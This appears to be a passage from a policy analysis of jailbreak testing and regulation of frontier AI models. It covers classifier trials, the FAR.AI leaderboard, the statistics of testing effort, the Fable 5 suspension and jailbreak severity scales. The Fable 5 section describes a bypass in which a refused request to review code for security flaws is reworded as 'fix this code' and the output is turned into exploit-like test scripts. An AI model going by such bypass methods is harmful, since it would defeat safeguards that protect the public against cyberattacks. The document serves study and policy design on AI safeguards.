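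Later results on hacking are less encouraging. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The result shows that in 2026 a small team could still break a leading model's cyber safeguards in less than a day. It does not show that progress has stopped, because the earlier figures concern biology.

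### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of trials on a single type of safeguard, its safety classifiers. In the first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody managed it, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

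Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it considered borderline.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses they found. But the demonstration lasted only a week, while a model stays available for months.

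*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of four later setups, all with paid outside testers. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Testing effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | 1, plus 1 borderline |
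| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 attempts | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 attempts | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 attempts | 0 in the paid programme |
| Production version | 198,000 attempts, about 1,736 hours | 0 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so Anthropic did not get its clean result by blocking many ordinary users. Refusal rates matter for a legal test because a useless chatbot that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test.

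The production version is probably better, but this trial alone does not establish it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by their rate of "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got adequate answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 in the older system, which had separate checks, and one in the production version. But they made far fewer attempts on the production version, about 198,000. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if the finds were independent.

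A footnote about the system with two successive checks contains a more direct warning. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If a developer had accurately reported only the paid programme's result, a regulator could have wrongly concluded that no universal jailbreak existed.

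### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, compared four companies' models under nearly identical conditions in the summer of 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these fields.

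| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored them to any of the four models, so someone who studied Grok would probably have done even better. A tester who ran only the random attacks would have ranked the models correctly but badly underestimated how vulnerable the weaker two were.

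All 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a live model and adjust to its answers, because running them on hundreds of requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. An attacker who wants answers to a handful of questions from one model would spend less.

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's own procedure, if one exists among attacks of this kind. It is not the price of breaking the model. The same figure applies to biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing. The bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so ten times as many random attacks without a success would have raised it roughly tenfold with no change to the model.

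The lower prices also depend on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a jailbreak for hacking requests on Grok 4.5 at $24, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A second method in the technical report, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, gives $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap preliminary screening. All three figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The models rank in the same order under each calculation, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

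The results are strong evidence of what developers can achieve by investing in safeguards. Timm and colleagues link the two better results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Newer models were not always better protected. Grok 4.5 resisted biological requests better than Grok 4.3, but was about as easy or easier to break in the other four fields.

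A failure on this test is much more informative than a pass. If 385 ready-made attacks reliably extract dangerous help from a model, its safeguards are inadequate, whatever a more sophisticated test might show. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and has proposed a minimum standard on that basis.

### The same model under static and adaptive tests

FAR.AI and the UK institute both tested GPT-5.6, which allows an unusually direct comparison. FAR.AI's 1,500 static attacks produced no universal jailbreak. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document, the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

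The difference has several possible explanations. OpenAI reproduced the institute's attacks and blocked them before release, so the safeguards may have been better by mid-July, when FAR.AI tested the model after launch. FAR.AI also used only chat, whereas the institute tested the model as an agent with tools. However, the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar methods, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

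The same caution applies to Fable 5. It was suspended after a bypass, and Anthropic restored it with a new classifier about two weeks before FAR.AI tested it. The clean result therefore covers only the repaired model's performance against attacks that were not designed with the new classifier in mind.

A law requiring models to pass a static test like FAR.AI's would have caught Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a real benefit. But it would not have required OpenAI to find the jailbreaks that the institute found. A rule that did so would need to require testers who can study the model's defences and keep trying new attacks, and to allow for results that vary with the testers' skill.

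### What 3,000 hours without a jailbreak can rule out

If a developer does hire such testers and they find no universal jailbreak, the result is more reassuring the longer they tried relative to how long attackers will try.

Assume that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the testers would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing:

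e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues use it for their $14,200 figure. After 3,000 hours without a jailbreak, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work.

People spend far more than 3,000 hours trying to break a popular model after release. If 100,000 people each spend two hours on it, they spend 200,000 hours in total. At a rate of 0.001 universal jailbreaks per hour, they would find 200 on average. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 hours of testing cannot rule out a rate of 0.001.

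To bring the bound down to one expected find in 200,000 hours, the developer would need 600,000 clean hours, or about 300 people working full time for a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one find in 200,000 hours is still 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take nearly 12 million clean hours. Red-teaming by people before release cannot provide that level of assurance, and a law requiring it would in effect ban the release of any widely used model.

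Anthropic's first two trials provide a rough check of the bound. After 3,000 hours of testing on the prototype without a universal jailbreak, the bound would allow up to 3.7 in the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration. Participants found one, or two counting the borderline case, which is within the bound. The check is only rough because Anthropic changed the system between the trials and the conditions of the demonstration favoured attackers.

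### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes a constant rate of discovery, but attackers learn as they go. In Anthropic's demonstration, all four people who answered every question did so in the last two of seven days. If the rate had been constant and the effort evenly spread, the chance of four independent successes all falling in those two days would have been less than 1%. Participants may have built on what they learned earlier in the week, and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have drawn more effort. In either case, a trial stopped after five days would have ended before anyone had answered every question.

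It also assumes that the attackers are as skilled as the testers. Most members of the public are much less skilled than a professional red-teamer, so the figure of 200 finds is too pessimistic for them, but a few may be more skilled. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system succeeded where a large paid programme had failed, and more hours from the original testers might never have revealed what those experts could do. Since a successful jailbreak can be copied, one very capable attacker may matter more than the average level of skill.

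The developer's actions after release also change the numbers. Banning people who repeatedly trigger its classifiers leaves attackers fewer hours to find jailbreaks, and fixing each weakness quickly reduces the damage a jailbreak does. The calculation covers only the discovery of jailbreaks, so its result is the same whether the developer fixes them in a day or ignores them.

Both assumptions are much less likely to hold when AI systems run the attacks. A thousand copies of an attacking program could put in 200,000 hours in just over eight days. At a rate of 0.001 finds per hour each, the copies together would average one find an hour. The rate could also jump whenever a better attacking model came out, even if the model under attack had not changed. A bound calculated from human testing in March might be of very little use to a regulator in judging attacks by a program released in June.

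An hour of automated attack may not be worth an hour of expert work. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people still beat the automated search. A thousand copies of one program may also duplicate much of each other's work. But that study dates from October 2025, and the models that drive such programs have improved a great deal since then. Nobody has published a reliable rate for converting automated hours into expert hours.

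Developers can use the same programs to test their own models, and they have some advantages. They know how their safeguards work, can see which attacks nearly succeeded and can run the tests before anyone else has access. With these programs, they could afford hundreds of thousands of test hours, which they could not by hiring 300 experts. The resulting bound would still apply only to attackers no better than the program used, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each stronger program, including those that appear after the model's release.

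## When a jailbreak counts as a failed test

A developer that keeps testing its model against stronger attackers should expect some attack to succeed eventually. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and the newest models still occasionally do. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the rate for chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

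It may also be mathematically impossible for any developer to get this rate to zero. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist behind the agency's attack taxonomy, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But a prompt that would get through may be too hard for any attacker to find, so the proof is a poor argument against a law that requires strong safeguards rather than perfect ones.

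Someone has to decide which jailbreaks are tolerable. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and no rule existed to settle the matter.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. The red-teamers who tested the model before launch found no universal jailbreak for hacking, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

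They did find a more limited jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's own safety document for the model, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement only if the institute's jailbreak did not unblock a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic released the model on June 9. A law that counted any jailbreak as a failed test would have stopped the launch.

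On June 12, Anthropic received the export-control directive over the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to CNAS, the administration argued that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak of a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had not immediately fixed the flaw and disabled access. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also broken the model's safeguards.

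Anthropic replied that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order. In a demonstration of the technique, the model found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

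Both accounts could be true. A company may leave a bypass open because it considers the bypass harmless, and officials who cannot check that judgement may see only a refusal to act.

The security researcher Katie Moussouris independently described what Amazon's researchers did. Willison (2026) quotes her description in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* and agrees with her that the ban was absurd. By her account, the researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

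Anthropic later described part of this result in more worrying terms, saying that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, because a script that tests a repair typically tries to exploit the flaw and checks that the attempt fails. The same attempt would succeed on unrepaired software.

Moussouris's account also suggests a limit to the experiment. Testing with known and planted flaws is a sensible way to find out whether a safeguard fails, because the researchers can check the answers. It is less useful for learning whether the bypass would let Fable 5 find subtle flaws that no weaker model can find, which was the main danger. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the flaws in the report. This shows that the demonstrated result was harmless, but it is much weaker evidence that the bypass technique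 was harmless.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depended on how its classifiers sort requests about hacking into four categories, which it published in early July. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do legitimately. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. The fourth category, "low-risk dual use", falls between these and includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

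Suppose the bookshop's owner worries about missing a disguised question and makes the chatbot's filter block everything about the last five chapters. A customer tricks the chatbot into describing the weather in the final chapter. The customer has got past the filter but still does not know who the murderer is. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and on June 30 it said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

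A legal test should therefore judge the content of the answer rather than count successful bypasses. If the owner cut the filter back to the last page, the chatbot would answer the weather question freely and nobody would have a bypass to report, yet the ending would be less well protected. A law that counted every bypass would encourage developers to shrink their margins.

But a developer could also excuse a serious finding by declaring afterwards that it fell within the margin. The Fable 5 finding could be classified in more than one way. Anthropic's categories treat fixing simple flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing an exploit as high-risk. Amazon's researchers arguably did all three. Anthropic called the whole finding routine defensive work, partly because every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same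 exploit demonstration. That is a reasonable argument about how dangerous the finding was, but it would be more convincing if the detailed categories had been public before the dispute. A testing rule could require developers to publish such categories before release.

### What the repair achieved

The new classifier misses the reported technique in under 1% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in those cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

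Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's experiment could therefore get much the same help as before, unless Opus's own safeguards prevent it. The repair matters mainly if someone uses the technique to look for flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

The repair's extra false alarms matter because nearly all coding requests are innocent, so even a small error rate blocks many of them. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If Anthropic widened the margin to catch the last malicious request and the false-alarm rate doubled, the classifier would block about 10,000 more harmless requests to stop one attack.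 That might be worthwhile if the attack could shut down a power grid, but it would hardly be worthwhile if the attack would only reveal a flaw that any scanner can find.

Defenders also bear this burden. Resilient Cyber's article reports that when its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, a classifier diverted the request to Opus 4.8.

### How broad "universal" is

A natural compromise is to tolerate narrow jailbreaks and treat universal ones as failures. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5, aiming to make every jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect successful attacks quickly. It therefore required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

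Testers disagree about how much a jailbreak must unblock to be universal. Anthropic's later classifier trials required answers to all eight target questions, while FAR.AI required success on 75% of the requests in one field. CNAS uses the term for added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A jailbreak that got answers to six of eight questions would meet FAR.AI's percentage but fail Anthropic's requirement. If a statute banned universal jailbreaks without setting the percentage, the questions and how detailed the answers must be, the developer would set them.

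Breadth is also an imperfect guide to danger. A jailbreak that works only once, but reveals an unknown flaw in software that most banks use, could do more damage than one that unlocks a hundred hacking tutorials. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that FAR.AI's results for Gemini were not a comprehensive assessment of the model's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. His point is sound, but it does not show that the jailbreaks FAR.AI found were mild.

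### Severity scales

Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks on a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it has been drafting with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available, and breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

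Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the assessor adds the four scores to reach a level. One of Anthropic's examples at CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks. An example at CJS-0 is an attack on a database that appears in common tutorials.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total score sets the minimum level. The assessor may raise the level, for example because nobody can repair the weakness soon, but may not lower it.

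Addition may look like a strange way to combine these criteria, since danger seems closer to a product. A technique that helps each attacker ten times as much, and that ten times as many attackers can use, is roughly 100 times as dangerous. But adding works if each point stands for a multiplication. If every point means three times the danger, scores of 2 and 1 represent factors of 9 and 3, and their sum represents 27:

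3² × 3¹ = 3²⁺¹ = 27

No score on such a scale can represent a factor of zero, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities needs a separate rule. Anthropic's rule is to stop at zero capability gain, which makes the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 unusually important.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a jailbreak rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, which scores ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, and reports that the proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation, so the industry seems to be settling on similar criteria, though two systems may still grade the same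 jailbreak differently.

CNAS proposed a scale for government use while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Its criteria are universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, the main addition, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, throughout a conversation or during a long task in which the model acts as an agent. A hacker who needs a model to carry out twenty steps gains little from a jailbreak that stops working after the first.

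The CNAS scale can also cover biological and chemical weapons, whereas CJS is only for hacking. But CNAS gives no formula for combining its four criteria, so two officials could agree on all of them and still disagree about the overall severity.

### Scoring the Fable 5 finding

The table applies Anthropic's criteria to the finding by Amazon's researchers. The scores are approximate readings of the public evidence.

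| Criterion | Evidence | Likely score | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration | 0 | Whether the technique would also reveal flaws that only Fable 5 can find |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, in existing and newly written code | Above 0 | Whether it works for other hacking tasks |
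| Ease of weaponisation | A simple request, followed by several manual steps | Low | How much of the work the model did |
| Discoverability | A confidential report at first, then a public description by June 16 | 0, then the maximum | Whether the request was so obvious that it deserved the maximum from the start |

On Anthropic's evidence, the assessor enters 0 for capability gain and stops. The finding is CJS-0, and the other three rows do not matter.

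Now suppose a government assessor thinks the technique would have given attackers at least a little help that other models could not give, and enters 1. All four scores then count. The technique was public by June 16, so it would get the maximum score for discoverability. A one-point change in the most disputed input could therefore raise the finding by more than one level. The government and Anthropic could both have used this scale in good faith in June and still reached very different results.

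The CNAS scale gives a less abrupt result. Universality would be moderate at most, since the evidence concerns one field, and depth would probably be moderate because the process took several steps. The result is at the low end of the criterion for unlocked content because that content was already available elsewhere, though the same dispute about what else the technique could reveal applies here. Diffusion was limited to a few expert teams at first and rose when the description became public.

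A scale would still have helped testers see which experiment could settle the argument. They could have used the bypass to ask Fable 5 to repair a set of difficult flaws that weaker models reliably miss. If Fable 5 found the flaws, the capability gain was real, and if it still missed them after a reasonable number of attempts, Anthropic's score of 0 would have had much better support. Someone with access to Fable 5 and a suitable set of flaws could probably have run the experiment in a few days, and officials could have waited for the result or restricted the model in the meantime.

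### Who assigns the score

In June, Anthropic assessed a jailbreak of its own model, published its conclusion and then drafted a scale that others might use to assess future jailbreaks. The company had the best access to the evidence, but it also had a lot of money at stake. Resilient Cyber warns that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, just as they doubt a software vendor that scores the flaws in its own products.

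In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to findings from FAR.AI, the nonprofit he leads, but dispute how severe they are. Developers also decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding. FAR.AI tests models before release for many of these developers, so an unknown researcher would presumably get no better response.

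Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a level but not lower it partly protects against a developer that wants to play down a bad result. However, the rule applies only after the initial scoring, so a developer could still enter a capability gain of 0 and end the process there.

Resilient Cyber would prefer that a neutral organization maintain the scale, such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI weaknesses. That system had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. The project's founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, MITRE, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The article's author is also a founding member, and so is not neutral about who should maintain the scale. Even so, a group with members from competing companies and government agencies is less likely than a single developer to adjust the criteria to favor one model.

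Scores can be biased even when the scale is neutral. CNAS therefore wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the attacks and their variants, try them on models from across the industry and assess the risk. Testing other models is the most useful step, because capability gain depends on what those models can do. But officials have interests too, and in June the government imposed controls and, by Anthropic's account, offered no written evidence. A requirement to publish the scores, with sensitive details removed, would make it harder for developers or officials to skew them in their own favor.

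Someone also needs to reproduce publicly claimed jailbreaks. A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5, which Resilient Cyber describes as an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model, but that statement and FAR.AI's clean result in July don't refute a later or different attack. Pliny's claim also doesn't show how much dangerous help the model gave. An assessor would have to repeat the attack on a range of harmful requests before scoring it.

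### When other models can do it too

Capability gain depends on the other tools available, so a jailbreak's score can fall without any change to the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Finding the flaw with a jailbroken model that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but doing so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

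This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. An attacker who can get the same help from a search engine gains nothing by jailbreaking a model, so engineers should spend their time on other jailbreaks.

Capability gain works less well as a standard that developers have to meet. Suppose a rival bookshop opens with a chatbot that gives away every ending. By this standard, jailbreaks of the original shop's chatbot would no longer matter, so its owner could stop maintaining the filter. If frontier developers reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, raises this concern in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

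The problem becomes worse if the comparison includes other jailbroken models, because two companies could each excuse a dangerous jailbreak by pointing to the other's. In June Anthropic used a stricter comparison, saying that other public models found the flaws without any bypass. A legal test should likewise exclude results that other models produce only when jailbroken. This would prevent companies from using each other's jailbreaks as excuses, but the baseline would still rise as capable models with weak safeguards spread.

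The date of the comparison also matters. To decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, an assessor needs to know what attackers can do today, but to judge whether a developer released a model responsibly, the assessor should ask what other tools could do on the release date. By the release-date standard, Log4Shell would remain a serious finding for a model released in early December 2021, even though it would be trivial for one released now. A regulator could record both scores with little extra work.

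### When a technique spreads

A jailbreak's score can also rise without any change to the model. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, and a public one gets the maximum. The Fable 5 technique went from confidential to public in a few days.

This criterion is useful to someone running a live service, because a public jailbreak needs a faster response than a secret one. But it biases tests done before release. Professional red-teamers normally keep their findings confidential, so almost every jailbreak they found would score 0. The rating would be lowest when the developer was deciding whether to release the model, and would rise sharply if anyone leaked the technique a month later.

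Confidentiality is weak evidence that attackers don't know a jailbreak. If one expert team found it within a few days, another could too, and a criminal group would not publish its discovery. A pre-release test should therefore rate how easy a jailbreak is to find based on the skill and time the testers needed, regardless of whether they kept it secret. This would also remove any advantage a developer might gain by pressing researchers to stay silent.

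After a model's release, a rule needs to specify what triggers a new assessment, such as publication of a jailbreak technique or evidence that criminals are using it. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that somebody is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A regulator would want the duty to reassess to begin well before a jailbreak reaches that point.

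Experience in software security is another reason for caution about tying legal duties to a severity score. For years, the US government set deadlines for repairing software flaws mainly by their CVSS severity scores, and much of the private sector followed. According to Resilient Cyber, research found that measuring risk by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing flaws at random. CVSS does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those requirements with a decision procedure that considers such facts.

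The same gap could appear with jailbreaks. A technique that is a nuisance on a customer-service chatbot becomes an emergency when the model can change a company's live systems. Customers can adjust for their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber expects most will not, as most did not with CVSS. A frontier developer sells one model for many uses, so testers should probably assume the most dangerous use the developer allows.

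### Choosing the required result

Applied to models that testers have already examined, the main candidates for a pass mark give very different results.

| Required result | Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak of any kind | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No universal jailbreak | Pass, by Anthropic's account | Fail | Fail |
| No universal jailbreak within five hours of expert work | Pass, by Anthropic's account | Pass | Probably fail |
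| No jailbreak that adds to attackers' abilities | Disputed | Depends on the comparison | Depends on the comparison |

If any jailbreak counted as a failure, every model in the table would fail, so the test could not help a regulator tell careful developers from careless ones. The five-hour limit risks being too lenient. The UK institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, so the model would have passed. A limit of several hundred expert hours would be more demanding.

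The last row comes closest to measuring whether the model makes serious harm more likely, which is what the public cares about, but it is also the hardest to measure and the easiest to dispute. A workable rule could use both kinds of evidence. Any universal jailbreak found within a set amount of testing effort would count as a failure unless the developer could show that it added nothing to attackers' abilities. A narrow jailbreak would count as a failure only if an independent assessor found a substantial gain in those abilities. Under that rule, Amazon's finding would not have been a failure on the evidence published in June, but the assessor could have ordered the missing experiment with difficult flaws.

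Any such rule also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, like the one in China's standard, so that a developer cannot pass simply by making its model refuse more. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

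A legal test should score harmful answers and refusals separately, since a good score for helpfulness does not make up for giving instructions on building a weapon. Any limit on refusals would also have to exclude disputed cases such as penetration testing. Professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 deliberately blocks it because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is authorised to do it. If a regulator counted those refusals as errors, developers would have to unblock the requests that are most useful to attackers.

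A developer can respond to a failed test without withdrawing the model. CNAS lists responses that range from patching a single jailbreak to fixing the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off all public access. In June the government's order led to a full public cutoff over a finding that would rank at the lowest level on Anthropic's own scale. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A rule that provides for partial restrictions would therefore have to require developers to build the means of applying them before release, including a way to verify users quickly.

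## How long rules, standards and test suites take to change

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in the 18 days between the government's directive and the lifting of the export controls. Legislatures and standards bodies work far more slowly. How long a new attack takes to enter the required tests therefore depends on who maintains the list of attacks. If the list is in a statute, the legislature has to vote to change it, whereas a tester can update a file of prompts the same day.

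| Layer | Documented dates or rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a way past a new model | Fable 5 released June 9, 2026; US government knew of the bypass by June 12 | 3 days |
| Repair by the developer | Directive on June 12; controls lifted on June 30 | 18 days |
| New models | Four from Google in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| Test questions in China | Whoever keeps the bank can replace questions without a new standard | Any time |
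| Developer's report on a leading model (EU Code) | Update at least every six months, with exceptions | 6 months |
| Developer's own safety framework | The EU Code and California's SB 53 both require a yearly check | 12 months |
| Chinese national standard | Technical document in February 2024; standard in force in November 2025 | About 20 months |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; review at least every two years | 2 years |
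| ISO/IEC technical specification | Review within three years of publication | 3 years |
| European harmonised standard | Requested in May 2023; first one in force in October 2026 | 41 months |
| EU AI Act | General evaluation due by August 2029, then every four years | 4 years |

Some of the intervals in the table show how long a piece of work took, and others show the longest gap a rule allows between reviews. A review can leave the text unchanged, so the real lag may be longer than the interval shown.

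The first row also calls for some caution, because new attack families appear less often than new jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5 within days, but their request to "fix this code" was arguably a new version of an old trick, the disguised question.

### Deadlines inside the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that signed it to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. They must do so sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because their safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective", as could easily happen when a new family of jailbreaks appears.

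Signatories also send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They must update it sooner if something seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The chapter's examples include a marked improvement in testing methods and a development that makes earlier tests a poor guide to the real world. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. If a developer learned on March 1 of an attack that its tests had missed and took three weeks to finish the update, the office would have the new report before the end of the month. But the chapter does not define a reasonable time, and the period starts only when the company becomes aware of the problem.

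A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and connections to other tools have not changed since the last report. This exception is poorly suited to red-teaming because attackers can get much better in six months while the model stays the same. The duty to update early would still apply, but it depends on the company noticing the new attacks and accepting that they matter.

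Frequent releases shorten the lag somewhat, because signatories must do a full risk assessment before they put a new model on the market. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. At that pace a company would release about 15 models in six months, and testers could try the latest attacks on each one. But they would have less time for each model, and the company may reuse parts of earlier assessments that it still considers appropriate.

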